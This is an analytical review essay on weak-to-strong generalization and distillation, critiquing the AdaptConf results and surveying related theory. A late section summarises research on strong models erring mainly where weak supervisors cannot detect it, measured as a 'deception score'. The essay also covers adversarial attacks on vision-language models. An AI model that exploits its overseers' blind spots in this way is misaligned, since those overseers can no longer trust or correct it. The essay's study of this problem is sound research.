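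FitNet did badly, as the group's earlier work would suggest, lowering the student's accuracy in ten of the eleven CIFAR-100 pairs and all three on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher's intermediate features may mislead a strong student more than its predictions do, and cite the One-for-All paper in support. But that paper is about teachers and students from different families, and five of the ten CIFAR-100 failures involve pairs from the same family, such as ResNet-20 and ResNet-56. A likelier explanation for those five is that the small network's features are worse, so copying them holds the larger one back. Guo and colleagues also overlook the one exception in their text, where FitNet raised VGG13's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.26% to 76.39% with VGG8 as its teacher.

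The few-shot tests used miniImageNet, where the model chooses among five new classes after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. With one example, the student, ResNet-36, scored 60.91% without a teacher. AdaptConf raised this to 61.50% with the weaker ResNet-12 as teacher and to 62.29% with ResNet-18. A second set of tests added a training stage designed for few-shot tasks, which raised the student's score without a teacher to 65.08%. AdaptConf's largest gains at this stage, 1.00 and 0.87 points, came from teachers that scored 65.26% and 66.51%. Because these teachers were better than the student, this is ordinary distillation. The gains with weaker teachers were 0.30 and 0.66 points.

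In the noisy-label tests, the researchers corrupted some labels, either at random or by swapping similar classes, such as labelling trucks as cars. On CIFAR-10, AdaptConf exactly matched the student's accuracy without a teacher, while the other methods lowered it. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.81 points when similar classes were swapped and 0.44 when the errors were random.

### Training on weak labels alone

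In a smaller group of experiments, the student trained only on the teacher's predictions, as in OpenAI's work. Guo and colleagues don't report the performance gap recovered (PGR) for these, but we can calculate it from their accuracies if we use the student trained on ground truth as the strong ceiling.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Vanilla KD | AdaptConf | Strong ceiling | Calculated PGR, vanilla KD | Calculated PGR, AdaptConf |
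|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B | 82.32% | 82.51% | 83.53% | 62% | 68% |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-101, ViT-B | 71.57% | 71.99% | 75.28% | 53% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 | 73.32% | 74.67% | 80.43% | 48% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, VGG13 | 72.13% | 72.93% | 75.26% | 63% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet-32×4 | 77.92% | 78.48% | 79.90% | 74% | 81% |

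This is the paper's best evidence for weak-to-strong generalization. Every student in the table beats its teacher, usually by several points, and none reaches its ceiling. Vanilla KD, which dates from 2015, accounts for most of the recovery. The six extra points of PGR that AdaptConf adds on ImageNet amount to only 0.19 points of accuracy, because the whole gap is 3.17 points.

The PGR figures may also be too high. Burns and colleagues had their weak language models label only examples that the models had not trained on. Guo and colleagues describe no such precaution, so their teachers seem to have labelled the same pictures they were trained on. A network is usually more accurate on those pictures than on new ones. MobileNetV2 may therefore have been right on considerably more than 66.85% of the pictures it labelled, in which case it passed some of the correct labels it had learned on to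 the student.

Even so, the students lost accuracy without direct access to the ground truth. With AdaptConf, ViT-B lost 1.35 points on ImageNet and 4.04 on iNaturalist, and ResNet-50 lost 6.31 points on CIFAR-100 when MobileNetV2 was the teacher. Hao and colleagues had found in *VanillaKD* that removing the ground truth lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points with BEiTv2-L as the teacher. The datasets and students differ, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Unlike a weak teacher, one that is right 88% of the time on ImageNet can nearly replace the correct labels.

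AdaptConf doesn't seem to reduce the student's dependence on correct labels, either. Removing those labels lowered vanilla KD's score by 1.30 points on ImageNet and 4.03 on iNaturalist, and AdaptConf's by almost the same amounts.

### The group's own warning about small datasets

*VanillaKD* had reported that refinements of distillation look better on CIFAR-100, and with short training, than on ImageNet with a stronger training recipe. Nine months later, four of its authors helped test a new refinement mainly on CIFAR-100. They used 240 passes through the data, a tenth as many as in their own stronger recipe.

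When the student also has the ground truth, AdaptConf beats vanilla KD by an average of 0.81 points over the eleven CIFAR-100 pairs and 0.38 over the three ImageNet pairs. The small data pitfall predicts a smaller lead on ImageNet, but the networks differ as well. The smallest ImageNet lead, 0.24 points, is with ViT-B, whose training recipe also distorted the images most heavily. AdaptConf's lead over AugConf is only about 0.3 points on both datasets. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

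The two convolutional students on ImageNet trained for only 100 passes. ResNet-50 reached 76.22% with the ground truth alone, and AdaptConf raised this to 76.94%. In *VanillaKD*, the same architecture reached 79.80% with no teacher, thanks to 300 passes and a better recipe. These training changes added about five times as much accuracy as the weak teacher did, and it is quite possible that the teacher's gain would shrink or vanish for a student trained this way. The group's earlier experiments give a good reason to check this, but the 2024 paper doesn't.

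### How AdaptConf did in other researchers' tests

Two later studies by other groups compared their own methods with AdaptConf and other methods. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated OpenAI's ImageNet experiment, with AlexNet supervising a DINO transformer. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet's training set and had it label pictures from the validation set, which avoids the problem of a teacher labelling pictures it was trained on. They mark the methods they had to program themselves, and AdaptConf is not among them, so they presumably used the Wang group's code.

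Averaged over ten runs, AlexNet scored 54.90% and the strong ceiling was 74.49%. Plain training on AlexNet's labels gave 66.83%, AdaptConf 67.88% and AugConf 68.26%. AdaptConf therefore helped with images by about one percentage point, but AugConf, the simpler loss it was meant to improve on, did slightly better. On text classification, AdaptConf did worse than plain training on the weak labels in all seven combinations of models and data that Jeon and colleagues tried.

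*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested the AdaptConf loss on three sets of yes-or-no questions, with a 14-billion-parameter language model as the student. When the teacher was GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, AdaptConf did worse than plain training on all three. On BoolQ, the student scored 62.83%, below GPT-2's own 64.91%. With a better teacher, AdaptConf beat plain training on two of the three sets.

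The printed formula could produce this pattern because $\beta$ gives the strong model's answer the least weight when that model confidently disagrees with the teacher. A very weak teacher is often wrong, so the strong model is more likely to be correct in those cases. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, because AugConf doesn't have this flaw and did even worse than AdaptConf on BoolQ with the same teacher.

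## Is weak-to-strong learning distillation in reverse?

Weak-to-strong learning looks like distillation with the networks swapped, so that the weaker one teaches the stronger. Whether the swap changes anything important depends on why distillation works, which researchers were already debating in 2019.

### Weak teachers as regularisation

Yuan, Tay and colleagues had small networks teach larger ones in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019), four years before OpenAI did. The larger networks also trained on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 scored 75.87% alone and 77.28% with MobileNetV2 as its teacher, although MobileNetV2 was only 68.38% accurate. One of the paper's five authors, Guilin Li, worked at Noah's Ark Lab.

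They then made MobileNetV2 the student and gave it teachers that they had barely trained:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | MobileNetV2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.38% |
| ResNet-18, after 1 pass through the data | 15.48% | 70.65% |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 75.87% | 71.05% |
| ResNet-50, after 50 passes | 45.82% | 71.45% |
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 78.16% | 71.04% |

A network that is wrong 85% of the time can't provide much information about which classes resemble each other, yet it helped almost as much as the fully trained version.

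Yuan and colleagues explained this by comparing distillation to label smoothing, a common form of regularisation. Label smoothing mixes the correct label $y$ with a uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class the same probability. At a temperature of 1, vanilla KD does the same with the teacher's prediction $p$:

$$\text{label smoothing: } (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,u \qquad\qquad \text{distillation: } (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p$$

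With three classes and $\alpha$ at 0.1, label smoothing turns the label (1, 0, 0) into about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03), which discourages overconfidence in the student. A high temperature makes $p$ nearly uniform too, so even a bad teacher could help by softening the target.

To test the idea, they made up a teacher that gave the correct class a probability of 99% and divided the rest evenly among the other classes, so it contained no information about which classes are similar. They then softened its output with a high temperature. MobileNetV2 reached 70.88% accuracy with this teacher, close to the 71.05% it reached with ResNet-18 as the teacher. Ordinary label smoothing gave only 69.32%, so it is not interchangeable with the made-up teacher.

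Other results suggest that regularisation is not the whole explanation. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that distilled students did better than a student trained with label smoothing. It also found that label smoothing could make a network more accurate but a worse teacher, which is hard to explain if all a student needs is a softer target. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) reports that on four text classification tasks distillation lacked the defining property of label smoothing, and that the choice of teacher determined how confident the student became. Regularisation probably accounts for some of distillation's benefit, and more of it when the teacher is poor.

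In *Vision Superalignment*, vanilla KD with a weak teacher improved nine of the eleven CIFAR-100 pairs by 0.1 to 1.7 points when the students had the ground truth. Yuan and colleagues got gains of that size from weak teachers, from copies of the student and from the imaginary teacher. On ImageNet, the imaginary teacher raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.65 points, and AdaptConf with a real weak teacher raised it by 0.72. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on "dark knowledge" as the explanation for the gain. Guo and colleagues included neither label smoothing nor an imaginary teacher in their CIFAR-100 comparisons, and they don't discuss the 2019 paper among their precedents.

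The two papers also report opposite results for one pair of networks. With MobileNetV2 as its teacher on CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 gained 1.14 points in the 2019 experiments and lost 1.79 in the 2024 ones. Part of the reason may be that Yuan and colleagues searched for a good temperature and weight, since a heavy weight on a weak teacher could easily hurt the student.

Regularisation can't explain the experiments that used no ground-truth labels. If $\alpha$ is 1 in the formulas above, label smoothing leaves only the uniform distribution, and the student learns nothing about the classes. But ResNet-50 learned the classes from MobileNetV2's predictions alone and made fewer mistakes than its teacher.

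### Students that copy badly

Burns and colleagues say their method is related to distillation. They point out that in born-again networks and Noisy Student, the student starts from random weights and has ground-truth labels, while their own students were pretrained and had only weak labels. Some of the vision paper's CIFAR-100 students also had only weak labels, but apparently were not pretrained.

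A student that perfectly copies its teacher is a success in distillation but a failure in weak-to-strong learning, where its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues note that plain training on unlimited data should produce such a copy, and they saw signs of this in their experiments. On reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, using the ground truth instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points. The ground truth would not be available in practice, but the gain shows how much the student lost by imitating the supervisor's errors. With the confidence loss, the difference was only about 5 points.

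Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that distillation students have surprising difficulty matching their teachers, even when they are large enough. Imperfect copying is a drawback when compressing a network, but weak-to-strong learning depends on it.

### Measuring the gain by the disagreement

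Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. It concerns regression, where models predict numbers rather than classes. Let $d(f, g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, $f^*$ the truth, $f_w$ the weak model and $f_{sw}$ the strong model after training on weak labels. Then, under certain assumptions,

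$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w)$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

Suppose two models estimate people's ages from photographs, and two of the photographs show the same 30-year-old. The weak model guesses 36 for one and 30 for the other, so its average squared error is 18. The strong model's features identify both photographs as the same person, so it has to give them the same age, and the closest it can get to the weak labels is 33. Its misfit with those labels is 9, and its error is also 9, which equals the weak model's error minus the misfit. The strong model removes only the errors that its features can't reproduce. If the weak model had guessed 36 both times, the strong model would have matched it perfectly, with no misfit and no improvement.

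The geometric proof assumes that the student's possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible predictions is also possible, and that the truth belongs to this set. Training finds the point in the set closest to the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

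The theorem doesn't require the teacher to be smaller than the student. It does assume that the student can represent the true function, and this is where the two directions differ. A pretrained strong model may come close, but a small distillation student often can't. A second version of the theorem adds an error term that grows with the shortfall. Charikar and colleagues also found that, with little data, a less expressive model could learn better features than a more expressive one, and they argued that the less expressive model should then count as the strong one.

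The theorem fits OpenAI's DINO experiment better than it fits most of the experiments in the vision paper. The DINO experiment trained only the final linear layer on fixed features, which satisfies the convexity assumption for regression, but the CIFAR-100 students also had to learn their features from the weak labels.

### Can weak labels be better than correct ones?

In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) analyze distillation and weak-to-strong learning in one framework. The teacher and student are both linear models, and the teacher counts as weak if it uses only some of the features available to the student. The student fits the teacher's labels exactly, so it copies the teacher's mistakes on the training examples.

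Even so, a student can learn better from the right weak teacher than from the correct labels. When there are more features than training examples, the student can't estimate them all, and the influence of minor features on the correct labels acts much like noise. A teacher that leaves out the right minor features gives the student cleaner labels. Ildiz and colleagues prove that this lowers the student's error, and they calculate which features to drop. When there are more examples than features, no teacher beats the correct labels.

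This conflicts with the idea that a student improves only by not copying its teacher's mistakes. The benefit is also limited, because under the power-law assumptions they studied, even the best possible teacher doesn't change how quickly the error falls as data grows. If four times as many correct labels would halve the error, four times as many weak labels would also halve it, but starting from a lower error.

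Real weak models are unlikely to drop exactly the right features. In a test on CIFAR-10, Ildiz and colleagues used three small convolutional networks to teach a pretrained ResNet-50. The students beat all three teachers, but none beat a ResNet-50 trained on the ground-truth labels. The vision paper's experiments with weak labels alone had the same result.

### Which way round to compare predictions

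Classification needs another measure of disagreement. Distillation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant when the teacher is fixed. Unlike a distance, it depends on the order of the two predictions. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student,

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

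Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the misfit theorem to classification, but only for the reverse direction, the opposite of ordinary training. They also had to deal with convexity, because a single standard classification layer generally can't produce the average of two such layers' predictions. They therefore trained a weighted average of many layers, such as 100, which leaves an error term that vanishes as the number of layers grows.

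In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved a similar result, assuming convexity, and gave a reason to prefer reverse KL for weak teachers. Given a picture of a cat, a good teacher assigns "tiger" a higher probability than "dog", and forward KL trains the student to do the same. A weak teacher might rank dog above tiger, with 70% for cat, 5% for tiger and 25% for dog. If the student assigns 95%, 4% and 1%, forward KL penalises it by 0.60, mostly because it gives dog much less probability than the teacher does, while reverse KL penalises it by only 0.25.

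The argument relies on the weak teacher's top-ranked class being right. Suppose the teacher assigns a 98% probability to "cat" for a picture of a dog, and the student assigns 50% each to "cat" and "dog". The penalty is 0.60 under forward KL and 1.27 under reverse KL, so reverse KL pushes the student harder to copy a confident mistake. Yao and colleagues justify trusting the teacher's main choices because it was trained on ground truth, and reverse losses did beat forward ones in most of their language-model experiments. That assumption deserves a separate test for a teacher like MobileNetV2, which is wrong about a third of the time on CIFAR-100.

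The Wang group kept distillation's forward direction for the teacher term in AdaptConf. If Yao and colleagues are right, that direction suits good teachers better than weak ones.

### Transferring knowledge and eliciting it

Distillation transfers the teacher's knowledge to the student, whereas Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to elicit knowledge the student already had. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so a weak supervisor would only need to show it which task to do. The difference matters for alignment because people can't transfer knowledge they don't have.

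The student must therefore have learned something before it is trained on the weak labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. The supervisors, models with about a billion parameters, labelled which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia did not outperform their supervisor. Later copies did, and their accuracy rose before levelling off.

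The paper calls pretraining an "essential prerequisite", which is too strong as a general claim. The experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, and a frozen model that has learned almost nothing provides few useful features to that layer. Its theory assumes a task so hard that an untrained strong model fails on it even with correct labels. The researchers acknowledge theoretical work showing weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, and limit their argument to language models. The vision paper's CIFAR-100 students also seem to be exceptions, though their gains may be inflated. These students learned the classes from imperfect labels, which is closer to the group's 2021 work on noisy teachers than to OpenAI's idea.

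Later vision work comes closer to that idea. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, which is a kind of model Guo and colleagues had not tested. Lang and colleagues, working on language models, trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer. They used the strong model's own answers for those questions and kept weak labels for the rest. AdaptConf was also meant to choose between the two sources for each example, but it relied on the strong model's confidence during training.

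Other researchers use weak teachers simply to improve strong models. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds a weak teacher early in training and removes it once the student matches it on validation data. OpenAI considered this kind of early stopping cheating, but it is legitimate here because the aim is faster training and correct labels are available.

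*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that training a strong language model to copy a weak one directly lowers its performance towards the weak model's level. Its method instead takes two weaker models, one better at the target task than the other, and applies the difference between them to the strong student's own base model. The result becomes the teacher, so the student learns the improvement without the weak models' other limitations. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tests its method both from weak to strong and from strong to weak. This kind of training is becoming hard to distinguish from distillation.

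### Failures outside the supervisor's knowledge

A student that knows more than its supervisor can also fail where the supervisor wouldn't notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked for such failures by giving language models conflicting goals. A weak model taught a strong one to prefer harmless replies, while the strong model was also either rewarded for harmful predictions or trained on separate data about helpfulness.

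The conflict made the student get some answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured the share of these errors that fell on cases the strong model knew and the weak one didn't, and called it the deception score. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on ground truth, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. In the reward modelling tests, the score was around 20% or more, and it exceeded 50% in some tests with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. It rose as the gap between the models widened. Some rise is natural, because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, but the score grew faster than that set of cases did.

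"Deception" suggests an intention that these experiments don't establish. Where the weak model is unsure or wrong, its labels push the student less firmly towards the right answer, so a competing goal could determine the student's answer even if the student has no representation of its supervisor's knowledge. But the problem remained when the researchers kept only the weak model's correct, confident labels, which doesn't fit this simple explanation very well. Putting a model of intermediate strength between the supervisor and the student reduced the problem somewhat.

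Whatever the cause, the pattern matters more for alignment than for compression. The student still judged harmlessness better than its supervisor in some of the tests with conflicting goals, so a student can become more accurate overall and still fail in the very cases where its supervisor is least able to catch the mistakes.

Accuracy can hide other weaknesses too. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial attacks on vision-language models, which make small changes to an image so that a model misreads it. Ordinary weak-to-strong training worked on unaltered images but typically failed to make the strong model resistant to attack, which the researchers attribute to the lack of adversarial images in the training data. Their remedy reweights the training examples and refines the weak model's guidance. The main results in *Vision Superalignment* are classification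 accuracies, so they don't show whether its students would have the same weakness.

### Large teachers again

Wang's group has since published distillation research in the usual direction, with small models learning from larger ones. In *Multi-Granularity Semantic Revision for Large Language Model Distillation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train small language models this way, in experiments with models of 0.1 to 13 billion parameters. Wang and Hanting Chen are among the ten authors.

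The student first writes some text. The method compares the two models' outputs to find the student's errors, replaces the faulty tokens (words or parts of words) with the teacher's, and regenerates the text from the corrected version. It also uses a KL loss with a small extra network that picks out the most informative part of the teacher's prediction, and it trains the student to reproduce relationships within longer stretches of text. The teacher supplies the corrections in this method, whereas AdaptConf was designed for cases where the student might be right and the teacher wrong.
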